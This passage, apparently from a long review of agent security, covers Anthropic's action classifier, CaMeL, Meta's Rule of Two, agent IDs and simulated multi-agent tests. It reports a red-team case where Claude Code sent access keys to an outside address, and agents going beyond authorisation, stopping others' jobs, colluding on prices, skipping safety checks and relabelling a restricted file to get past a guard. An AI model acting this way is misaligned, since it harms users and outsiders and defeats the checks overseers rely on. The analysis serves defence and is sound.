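The other remedy is to have a model approve actions, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Read-only actions and edits to files in the current project go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a fast classifier gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the classifier considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict counts. A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a person.

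The classifier receives what the user wrote and the action the agent is about to take. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can mislead it. But it also cannot trace where a detail came from. If it were checking the invoice agent, it could not determine whether the account number for a payment came from the supplier register or from a fraudulent email.

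Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but took something the user said as consent. It could make the same mistake with the invoice agent by treating an instruction to "clear the backlog" as consent.

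In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. This is a good reason to prefer it to a tired person, but it may not be better than an attentive one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The same article reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, wanted more independent confirmation. It is also unclear how much the classifier contributed, because the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09% of attempts on average without it or any other added safeguard. The testers had also tuned the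 attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often.

### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic combines these parts differently in three products, and the main reason is how well each product's users can supervise an agent.

Claude.ai is primarily a chat service, but it can also write and run code. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a temporary container, a sealed-off workspace that lasts for one session. It cannot affect the user's computer, so the user has nothing to supervise. But the agent can do less because it cannot access the user's files or keep anything between sessions.

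Claude Code works on the programmer's own machine because a coding agent is not much use without the programmer's files and tools. Anthropic started with approval prompts, reasoning that programmers can read a command and judge the risk. Users grew tired of the prompts within weeks, and the company added a sandbox.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom could not judge such a command even if they read it carefully, so Anthropic built a boundary that does not rely on their judgement. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can access only the folders that the user has shared and Claude's own settings folder. The user's passwords are kept outside the virtual machine.

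This stronger isolation caused new problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part of the agent that handles conversation and planning out of the virtual machine and left the code inside. A less obvious problem came up when companies evaluated the product. Many of them run security software that monitors the programs on every employee's computer for suspicious activity, but this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. The virtual machine had partly disabled another safeguard, and an operator who only counted safeguards would not have noticed.

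An internal exercise in February 2026 tested a different weakness. A researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a friendly email asking for help running a prompt. The prompt looked like ordinary set-up instructions, but one step was to send the colleague's access keys to an outside address. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repetitions.

Training against prompt injection teaches a model to distrust instructions that come from anyone other than its user. In this case the instructions came from the user, so that training gave the agent no reason to distrust them, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would also have followed them. Its engineers concluded that only safeguards in the environment could have helped. A rule that blocks uploads to unknown addresses works whatever the reason for the upload, and denying the agent access to the keys prevents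 it from sending them.

The conclusion holds for training, although a check that judges actions might also have helped. By August, Anthropic had given its action classifier a category of actions it should never approve, including sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which might make a deceived employee suspicious. The classifier can still fail to recognise such an action, whereas a block on the address doesn't depend on recognising it.

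### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates the two. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against the operator's rules before any tool acts on it.

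Suppose the firm asks to have a supplier's March invoice paid. The planner's program might find the invoice, have the second model extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier register and pay. The planner wrote these steps before anyone opened the invoice, so hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step. The text could still make the second model report a false amount or account. The rules deal with this by requiring, for example, that an account number come from the register.

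CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with security guarantees, while an undefended system solved 84%. Later tests have mostly found a larger loss than these seven points. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of tasks, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 seconds for the paper's own system. Both tests come from developers of rival systems, who had little reason to get the best performance out of CaMeL.

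*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also presents a rival to CaMeL, but its test helps show that CaMeL's rules lower task completion. With the same model, CaMeL completed 66.7% of banking tasks with its rules switched off and 37.5% with them on. Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information, which strict rules forbid.

Separating the planner from the reader reduces task completion even without rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without rules on industrial maintenance tasks. Its completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than an undefended system's on average across five models, and 13.4 points lower on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write a program that handles each tool's answer before seeing one, so it needs an exact description of the format. The researchers had to add these descriptions themselves,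 as CaMeL's developers had, and differences in this preparation may explain some of the disagreement between tests.

In a separate test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so on this evidence an operator with a leading model would accept substantial drawbacks for a small gain. The researchers warn against relying on these low rates, because attackers who adapt to a model have broken through every leading model in larger trials. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how well a model resists attacks.

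The guarantee has a gap when agents work in teams. Each agent was secure on its own, but a few attacks succeeded when one agent handed work to another. The first agent treated a web page as untrusted, then included text from it in its instructions to the second, which treated the whole message as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by passing outside information through a separate channel. No attack then succeeded, but the change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

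Other researchers are trying to help agents complete more tasks under such restrictions. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes judging each part of an action by its role, so that an untrusted document may supply the text of a message but not its recipient. On the three strongest models tested, this raised task completion by 8 to 16 points over CaMeL at the same level of security, although the agents still completed fewer than half of their tasks. Work on a computer screen is even harder, because the planner has to allow for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such work averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo.

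### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to limit prompt injection, one that an operator can apply without a special interpreter. It asks whether an agent

- processes untrustworthy inputs,
- has access to sensitive systems or private data, and
- can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta advises that, until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any one session: it can take in hostile text, it can reach something of value, and it can do something with what it reaches. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval. Meta's reasoning is that the worst attacks require all three.

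The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads other people's invoices, sees the firm's accounts and moves money. The firm could let it read only invoices from a verified source, though a verified supplier can still send a wrong one. The firm could remove the agent's access to its accounts, but then the agent could not do the job. Or it could restrict payments, so that the agent pays approved accounts by itself and prepares other payments for a clerk to confirm. Most firms would probably choose this third option, which fits Meta's example of a travel assistant that asks before it books or pays.

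Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. This last limit matters because the rule relies on human approval in the most dangerous cases. A clerk who confirms fifty payments a day may be no more alert than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

### Harm within granted access

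The limits described so far have remedies, though some are expensive. The most serious limit would remain even if every safeguard worked as intended, because a boundary can block access that an agent's task does not require but cannot distinguish proper from improper use of the access that it does.

The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers. Suppose it makes two payments to the same regular supplier, for the same amount and through the same tool, one for goods that arrived and one for goods that did not. Both pass the operator's safeguards, because the bank is an approved address in the sandbox, the credential is valid, and the supplier's account is on the approved list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions there are authorised. Whether each payment is proper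 depends on whether the goods arrived, which the payment itself does not show.

A firm can narrow the gap by taking away the agent's permission to mark goods as received and having the payment tool check for a delivery record made by warehouse staff. That would stop this harm, and firms divided these duties among human employees long before there were agents. But the check works only if someone other than the agent knows whether the goods arrived and records it. If a consultant bills for worthless advice, there may be no record showing that it was worthless. A cap on payments limits the loss, though it doesn't ensure that any given payment is correct. If the agent can pay at most 5,000 euros at a time and 40 times a day, the firm can lose at most 200,000 euros a day.

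Attackers can exploit the same gap without hiding any instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate line of attack from prompt injection. For example, an attacker can forge an invoice that lists the attacker's own account number, and an agent that pays it is doing the task it was given. Separating instructions from data doesn't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to act on the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports only two successful attacks on its own system in 1,296 attempts, and both were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay as a document instructed, and the attacker had replaced the document. Four independent systems, including CaMeL, left such cases unsolved or outside their scope. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that rules on the flow of information can stop the attack only by blocking every payment that relies on an untrusted document. Such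 rules would block most of an invoice agent's payments.

An operator's safeguards can also miss failures that involve no attacker. Microsoft describes a task in which its agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut down the machine, and no boundary stopped it.

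Microsoft currently requires human approval for every change the agent makes and blocks deletions, but it does not want to keep this arrangement. It argues that people who approve everything are still running the system "one click at a time". It is building a guard outside the agent that checks the operation, the target and the evidence, and allows an action only if the risk is low and the evidence is current. This is another judging check, and Microsoft calls it the least settled part of its design. In the case of the undelivered goods, the guard would have to find out who recorded the delivery and, if it was the agent, hold the payment until someone had looked in the warehouse.

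## How can outsiders protect themselves from agents they did not build?

An operator's safeguards protect other people only if the operator has set them up well. A supplier, a bank or a website that deals with the firm's invoice agent cannot inspect the agent's training or sandbox, and may not know that it is dealing with an agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, explains that organisations have little or no control over the identity of agents that consumers bring. If a customer has given an agent their password, the organisation may struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

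Good alignment does not solve this problem for outsiders, because the agent may be aligned with somebody else. When the invoice agent queries the bill for the goods that never came, the supplier's debt-collection agent may reply. That agent can serve the supplier faithfully and still press for payment until a tired clerk gives in.

### When everyone has their own agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when several people's agents compete for something scarce. They built 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, in which researchers share a computing budget, programmers need their changes merged before a release, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and groups place a joint food order or travel booking. In each scenario they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, with a team of agents that each served one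 person and could message each other. They used up to five leading models and normally ran each combination 20 times.

| Setting and measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible result | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging code: share of the best possible result | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

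In the joint orders, one person made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

When agents shared a computing budget, those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without the owners' agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so the group's score doesn't reflect the loss to the owners of the stopped jobs.

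However, these agents often served their own users badly too. In teams of sixteen, only 10% of Sonnet 5's agents ever acted. In the joint orders, an agent made a baseless claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to identify these claims, including those made by teams of Opus 5 agents, and did not check its verdicts against human judgement. The study is therefore better evidence that current agents coordinate badly than that a perfectly loyal agent harms outsiders, though the stopped jobs come closest to showing such harm.

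The remedies differed in who could apply them. In the joint orders, agents often checked out too early. The request had been sent to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of runs, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with a rule in the ordering system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of runs with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% in reruns without the rule. An ordering platform could impose this rule without changing anyone's agent.

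In the clinic, better instructions to every agent alone raised success to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above what the coordinator achieved. A real clinic could publish the same instructions but could not make other people's agents follow them.

### Why owners' instructions leave gaps

Owners could tell their agents how to treat other people, but they will never cover everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing an AI system's objective to an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete if it fixes a reward

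r(a, s)

for every action a that the hired person might take in every state of the world s. Such a contract would align the person's incentives with the employer's goal perfectly, but in practice nobody can write one. If just thirty yes-or-no circumstances mattered to a job, there would be 2³⁰ states to cover, which is more than a billion. People fail to foresee some circumstances and find others too costly to write down. They leave out still others because no court could verify them afterwards. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday probably doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop.

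The score that a developer uses to train an AI system has the same gaps, for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard these gaps as routine and largely unavoidable. Instructions to a finished agent are just as incomplete. For example, "Clear the backlog by Friday" leaves out nearly everything about how to treat suppliers. Such gaps are more dangerous for outsiders than for owners, because an owner notices a gap sooner when it harms the owner than when it harms someone else.

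Rewarding what is easy to measure can widen the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom: a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. A developer who rewards an invoice agent for speed may likewise get an agent that handles disputes carelessly.

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. People sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose, so that a judge who knows more about the circumstances can fill them later.

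Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also need outside norms. They want developers to build AI that can work out what those norms require in each case, since it may be acceptable for a robot moving boxes to break a vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. That would still be a form of alignment, but courts can also hold people liable for ignoring the norms. If a person breaks the vase, somebody can find out who did it and make them pay. An agent has no wages to lose, so a claim for damages has to reach a person or company behind it.

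### Three functions of agent infrastructure

Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, in which Chan and colleagues propose shared systems that would help make this connection. The systems would tie an agent's actions to somebody responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm. Agent IDs are the main proposal for tying actions to somebody.

Escrow is one way to structure dealings between agents. The invoice agent could send the money to a third party, which would pass it to the supplier only after the warehouse confirmed delivery. Neither side would have to trust the other's agent, but the third party would need reliable information from the warehouse.

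A website can also create a separate entrance for agents, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a malicious message spread from agent to agent, the site could close that entrance and keep the ordinary one open for people. The site could attract agents to the channel by letting them make more requests per minute there. But agents that can use ordinary web pages may not use a separate entrance. Chan and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that agents still had difficulty with pages designed for people, and that the chance to establish agent channels might not last. Some agents now shop on ordinary websites through their users' accounts.

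The simplest way to repair harm is a rollback, which cancels or reverses an action. If the invoice agent pays a bill twice, the bank could reverse the second payment, much as banks already void fraudulent ones. But a merchant cannot plan well if orders may be cancelled, and a firm may supervise its agent less carefully if somebody else pays for the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for the protection through insurance premiums or deductibles. A rollback also cannot undo a physical injury. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature than other kinds.

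### How an agent ID would work

An agent ID is a record attached to one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. It contains at least a unique identifier, and can also link the agent to a legal identity and include certificates about it. Chan and colleagues leave many details open, including who should make and verify the claims in an ID, so the following is one possible arrangement.

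Suppose an agent claiming to represent the firm's regular supplier asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. Fraudsters often make this request, so the firm wants to know whether the agent really represents the supplier and has the authority to ask.

The supplier would have registered the agent with an issuer, perhaps a bank that had already verified the company's identity. The issuer signs an ID stating that the agent acts for the supplier, that it may send invoices and answer questions about them, and that the ID expires in a month. The supplier has not authorised it to change bank details, so the ID does not list that power.

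The firm's supplier portal first checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether the issuer has cancelled the ID. Someone else could have copied the ID, so the portal also checks that the sender is its rightful holder. The supplier's system has a private key, which is a long secret number, and the ID contains a matching public key. The portal sends a fresh random number, the supplier's system signs it with the private key, and the portal verifies the signature with the public key. Someone who had copied only the ID could not produce that signature. Finally, the portal compares the request with the powers listed in the ID and refuses to change the account because the ID does not grant that power.

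Suppose the same agent bills the firm for goods that never came, and the firm pays. The ID does not prevent this, because the agent is authorized to send invoices. But the firm has a signed request and the name of the company accountable for it, so it does not have to find out who sent the bill. It can block the agent, ask the issuer to cancel the ID, and try to recover the money from the supplier, though it still has to prove that the goods never arrived. If the agent had passed part of the job to other agents, the ID could link their actions to the original agent.

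Criminals can steal IDs. NIST warns that many access tokens work for anyone who obtains them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Requiring proof of a private key, as the portal does, makes many stolen tokens useless. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. But a thief who also stole the private key would pass the check, and so would the supplier's own agent after a successful prompt injection. Early expiry and narrow powers limit the damage in both cases.

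An ID is also no more reliable than its issuer. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more reason to seek certification. A careless issuer of agent IDs could likewise attract operators of untrustworthy agents.

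Agent IDs can also reduce users' privacy. An intermediary can keep the holder's name off the ID and reveal it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. But a log of everything an agent did under one ID would still reveal a lot about its user. If such logs leaked, attackers could learn which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit, then plant prompt injections on those sites. Losing anonymity could also deter whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues accept that linking agents to legal identities won't be appropriate everywhere. Requiring this link seems reasonable for a bank transfer but would be hard to justify for reading a newspaper.

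### How far adoption has come

Parts of such a system exist, mostly for use inside companies. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit that permission to, for example, one payment to one supplier instead of general access to an account. Transaction Tokens, a standard under development, is meant to ensure that permissions narrow as one agent passes work to another.

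Standards for consumers' agents are less advanced. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and others are building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on digital identity, told NIST that the systems agents rely on for identity and access are "still maturing".

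Two proposals from 2025 address the open web and payments. In Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare helped develop, an agent's operator signs the agent's web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate describing what the agent may buy, and the merchant and payment company can check it before money moves. Checking the mandate would reveal an unauthorised purchase more directly than checking a general ID could.

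Official work on agent identity has not yet produced a finished system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a NIST project in February. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration. The project was still soliciting comments in November. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government itself had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

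Sites that want to require IDs also need a way to enforce that requirement. In the 2025 talk, Chan called this an important open question and suggested adapting sites' existing anti-bot software to turn away any agent without a valid ID. The software would have to recognise an agent that does not identify itself, which is difficult if the agent uses a person's browser and account.

### An agent that would not identify itself

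The law may give outsiders little help, as a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of the site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

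Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the reasoning was that Amazon had not authorised the access, and it did not matter that its users had.

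On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction. It held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because the users had done so with the assistant as their tool. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief arguing for this interpretation, the court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also objected that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

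For now, a website in the court's territory cannot count on the anti-hacking law to stop a company whose agent acts for a user and does not identify itself. But the decision does not give agents a right to conceal what they are. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, and the case continues. Amazon may also have other legal claims.

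Amazon can still use technical means and its market power. The court left its ruling in place in September. Later that month, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint. The complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers.

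ID systems may favour large platforms such as Amazon. A shopping agent is far less useful if it cannot shop at Amazon, so its developer has a strong reason to accept Amazon's terms. A small shop that made the same demands might lose customers. Chan and colleagues add that a dominant company could refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs, and that a poor system could be hard to replace once everyone depended on it. They cite, as a comparison, the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which does not verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the protocol.

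A firm gains little from adopting IDs until other parties recognise them, but rollbacks and human review help even when few others use them. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might start with such measures. The ordering platform's rule in *Worse Together* has the same advantage, since it required no agreement on a common standard.

### Agents that need nobody's cooperation

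Refusing to deal with an agent works only if the agent needs something from the person refusing. The scammer in Chan's example does, but an agent that breaks into a server does not need permission, and an agent that writes malicious software on its owner's computer may not need outside services until the software is ready. Outsiders have to protect themselves from these agents with ordinary security measures, such as fixing software flaws and keeping backups.

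IDs could help a little. If most legitimate agents had them, sites could treat unidentified traffic with more suspicion, just as browsers warn users about websites without a secure connection. Chan and colleagues also suggest that people and agents who encounter harmful behaviour should be able to report it, which matters most for agents on private computers, where no AI company or cloud provider can monitor them. But Chan and colleagues are unsure whether the victim of an anonymous agent would know enough to help an investigator.

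## What happens when rules inside and outside the agent are tested side by side?

In 2026 several groups of researchers built simulated workplaces, markets and towns in which they could change an agent's instructions, the checks around it, or both, and then count the harm. These experiments compare measures inside and outside the agent more directly than separate studies of training and safeguards can. However, the inside measure is usually a rule in the agent's prompt, which works through the agent's disposition but is not itself a trained disposition. Its effect depends on how well the developer has already trained the model to follow instructions. None of the researchers trained a model in two different ways and then tested each version with and without enforcement.

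### A guard that checked the wrong record

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a restricted file and a task that needed a specialist. The agent could choose a specialist in its own organisation or one at another organisation, but the file could go to the other organisation only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised removal of its sensitive parts. The agent had up to six actions and could also summarise or relabel the file. To put pressure on it, Abdullah X lowered the score for keeping the work inside from 10 to 8, 5 and finally 2, while the score for sending it outside stayed at 10. Asking for approval first always earned 9, so an honest agent never had to give up more than one point.

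Four models went through 96 scenarios under each of six conditions, which makes 384 episodes per condition.

| Condition | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Full rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Full rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 93.2% |
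| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

With no rule, the agents never broke the restriction when the inside route offered the same reward as the outside one, but broke it in 20.8% of episodes at the highest pressure.

The first guard checked each action against the file's current permission. In a quarter of the scenarios, an ordinary change such as relabelling could switch that permission from forbidden to allowed. The original restriction still applied, but the guard did not check it. All 22 violations happened in these scenarios. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the current permission blocked the outside route, then relabelled the file and sent it. The invoice agent could exploit the same weakness if its payment tool paid for anything recorded as delivered, because the agent can record deliveries itself.

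In this test, whether a rule covered relabelling apparently mattered more than whether it was in a prompt or a program. The full prompt told agents that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift a restriction on it. The first guard had no such rule. The second guard did cover relabelling, because it checked the original restriction and any recognised approval, and it let nothing through. The result therefore refutes the simple view that code works better than instructions, but doesn't establish the opposite. The two conditions also differed in what the agents knew. Those facing the first guard had read that it checked the current permission, which may have helped some of them find the gap.

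The full written rule and the second guard also reached their perfect scores in different ways. Under the written rule, no agent tried to break the restriction. Under the second guard, agents tried in 51 episodes. The guard blocked them every time, and in 44 of those episodes the agent went on to finish the task properly. The prompt's success therefore depends on the model following the rule, while the guard worked even when agents tried to break the restriction.

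The number of violations under the first guard varied widely by model. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22, Mistral Small 4 committed the other four, and the remaining two models committed none. In a smaller follow-up on high-conflict cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past the same guard in 25.0% of episodes. An operator who had tested the guard only with GPT-4.1 Mini would have seen no violations.

Abdullah X built the gap on purpose, so the experiment measures how often agents use such a gap but gives little evidence of how often real guards have one. The workflow was also very simple, with a single agent making all the decisions. Although there were no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

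A second experiment, with 960 episodes, found that merely showing agents a limit can change their behaviour. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the system cut any request above 30 down to 30. When agents that needed less than 30 could see this limit, slightly more of them asked for exactly 30. Among agents told to maximise everybody's welfare, the count rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding a short instruction to the prompt to request only what the task needed brought it to zero.

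### Making disobedience expensive

A guard blocks an action, but an operator or a regulator can instead leave the action possible and penalise it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) base a general theory on such penalties. They argue that alignment should move from the agent to the institutions around it, as a complement to training. They borrow a distinction from the study of human institutions, in which a norm states what people must do and a rule adds an "or else". In their view, training and prompts give an agent only norms, which it may override when they conflict with its goal, and adding a sanction turns a norm into a rule.

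They express this as a change in the agent's payoff. If an action a is worth u(a) to the agent, the institution changes that to

u(a) − S(a),

where S(a) is the sanction for the action. If the sanction is larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule, then obeying is its best choice. Pierucci and colleagues say that this holds whatever the agent's internal preferences are, which goes too far. The formula assumes that u measures what the agent is really pursuing. A fine does not deter an agent that wants something money cannot affect, unless the fine leaves it unable to act.

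In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. The price of a product fell as the firms made more of it. If each firm kept to one product, both could charge more than if they competed. The agents could not talk to each other, but earlier research had found that language models divide markets this way without being told to.

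The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using three models alone and in pairs. The first condition had no rules. In the second, each agent's prompt banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the public market figures and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by diversifying.

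| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, and its average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models. It did so by repeatedly penalising firms, not just threatening them. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

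There are two reasons for caution. First, the program issued penalties when production became too concentrated or specialised, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from the same two measures. An agent that found another way to overcharge customers would have avoided penalties without raising its collusion score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Second, the agents under enforcement received better instructions. Each round they read a notice about their own standing, with advice to diversify, while the agents under the ban read the same general text every time. No condition included the notices without fines, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the advice.

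### An offender that punishment did not stop

The market agents had instructions to maximise profit, and fines reduced that profit. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment on agents with more varied goals, in a simulated town where ten agents could work, talk, vote and commit four kinds of crime. They ran the town 79 times across four studies, with each run lasting two or three simulated days. They always used a Grok model, because Grok had produced the most violent town in an earlier project. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict, including by physical confrontation.

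Punishment did not reduce crime at first. Over five runs per condition, the agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, and 260 and 267 under two versions of enforcement. Victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and they seldom did. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere, and reports rose to about one for every three crimes.

In this third study, the researchers compared two kinds of proof. Reports were proven 92% of the time with a shared record of signed actions, and 42% of the time with witness reports alone. This difference was mostly built into the experiment, because the researchers based the chance that a witness report would succeed on Australian police statistics and counted a report as proven whenever the shared record contained the crime. The runs could test whether better proof changed the agents' conduct. With the shared record, total crimes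 fell from 154 to 118, and they were lower in four of the five pairs of runs. Among the nine agents other than Anchor, crimes fell from 28 to 11. The prompts also told agents how certain proof was, so the reduction may have come from telling them this.

Anchor did not change its behavior after being sanctioned. It committed 86% of the crimes in this study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, which its profile called for. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so the system put the agents it depended on for information at risk.

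It would be easy to conclude that punishment does not work on AI agents, but a condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give for deterrence suggests a second explanation. A penalty deters a self-interested agent if

p × S ≥ G,

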